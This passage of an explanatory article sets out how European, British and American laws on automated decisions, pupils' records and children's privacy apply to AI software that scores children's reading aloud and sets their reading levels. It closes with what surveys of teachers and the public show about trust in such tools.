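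A school can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone else act on the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court could reason the same way about a reading score if a school always gives extra lessons to children below the cut-off. It would still have to decide whether the lessons affect a child significantly, as a special school placement probably would and a choice of book would not.

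The same court ruled in 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person facing such a decision must get an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. Diego's mother could then learn that he missed the middle category by five words, and that the software had rejected seven words because of how he pronounced them.

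These rules may change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that EU governments had agreed a position on amending the GDPR but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, so a reading level may still count as solely automated if a teacher approves every level without reading it.

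For everyday disputes, older rules may be more useful. In England, parents whose child attends a school maintained by a local authority can ask to see the child's educational record, and the school has 15 school days to respond. This right applies whether a teacher or a program set the child's reading level.

### American rules on records and voices

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main American law on pupils' records, covers schools that receive federal education money. These schools must let parents inspect their child's records within 45 days of a request. A recording that a company keeps on the school's behalf usually counts as a record if it relates directly to an identifiable child. Under the contract terms Ortiz describes, Amira Learning stores audio without names, so a district might argue that a recording no longer counts.

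A school may not destroy a record while a parent's request to see it is pending. If Diego's mother asked for the recording on the day of the test, a rule to delete it within 48 hours should not apply until she had heard it. But most parents will learn the score only after the recording has been deleted.

She can also ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading, and she is entitled to a hearing if it refuses. She can use this right to correct mistakes in recording facts, but not to contest a teacher's grade or professional opinion. She could probably challenge a correctly read word marked as an error, but probably not a decision that Diego needs phonics. If she loses the hearing, she can add a statement to the file. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals can't sue under FERPA.

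Another federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, restricts companies that collect information online from children under 13, including recordings of their voices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has let schools consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the information only for the school's educational purposes, so a school can lawfully record children whose parents never signed anything. The law protects privacy but does not give anyone a right to a correct score.

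Parents have stronger rights when a school evaluates a child for a disability. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the school may not rely on a single measure, and parents who disagree with its evaluation can ask for an independent one at public expense. But a screening test used to plan teaching doesn't count as an evaluation, so Diego's mother couldn't use these rights to contest his extra lessons.

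Ortiz counted 24 states with laws or resolutions on AI in education as of May 2026. Idaho's Senate Bill 1227 bans AI from replacing teachers, requires purchases to comply with privacy law and lets the state keep a list of approved tools. Nevada bars public schools from using AI to do the work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers. California's Assembly Bill 1159, as Ortiz describes it, would stop companies from training generative AI on pupils' data and let people sue over violations. New Mexico had no pupil privacy rules specific to AI as of May 2026.

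None of the measures in Ortiz's brief gives parents a right to have a person set or review a reading level. Idaho's ban protects teachers' jobs, but a district could keep every teacher and still use software to assign children to reading groups.

### What teachers and the public think

Opinion surveys rarely ask who should set a child's reading level. The closest is the survey of educators that Klein reported. More than twice as many respondents thought adaptive software was more accurate than the alternatives as thought it was less accurate, and the other 38 percent took neither side. The question was about accuracy, so an educator could prefer the software's score and still want a teacher to make the decision. It also covered adaptive tools in general, and someone who trusts a silent test may not trust one that scores a child's accent.

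Teachers give more cautious answers to broader questions about AI. In autumn 2023, the Pew Research Center asked 2,531 American public school teachers whether AI tools in schools do more harm or good. A quarter said more harm than good, 6 percent said more good than harm, 32 percent said about equal amounts, and 35 percent were unsure. Schools were then at an early stage of using AI, and the question did not distinguish worries about pupils cheating with chatbots from worries about automated reading levels.

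In the 2025 PDK Poll, an annual survey of about a thousand American adults, nearly seven in ten opposed giving AI software access to pupils' personal information, such as grades. The sample wasn't limited to parents, and the question mentioned a risk but no benefit. More people might have agreed if the question had described software that finds struggling readers sooner.

The Greek teachers distrusted AI and still let its harsh mistakes affect the marks they gave, so even a survey that found teachers distrustful of AI would not show that they check it carefully.

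A more useful survey would describe a specific decision, such as whether a seven-year-old should miss science for extra reading lessons. Parents could choose between a teacher's judgement, a program's score that the teacher can change, and the score alone, then choose again after learning how often each is wrong. Parents of English learners and of children with speech disorders would need their own samples, because a national sample of a thousand adults would include too few of them to report separately.
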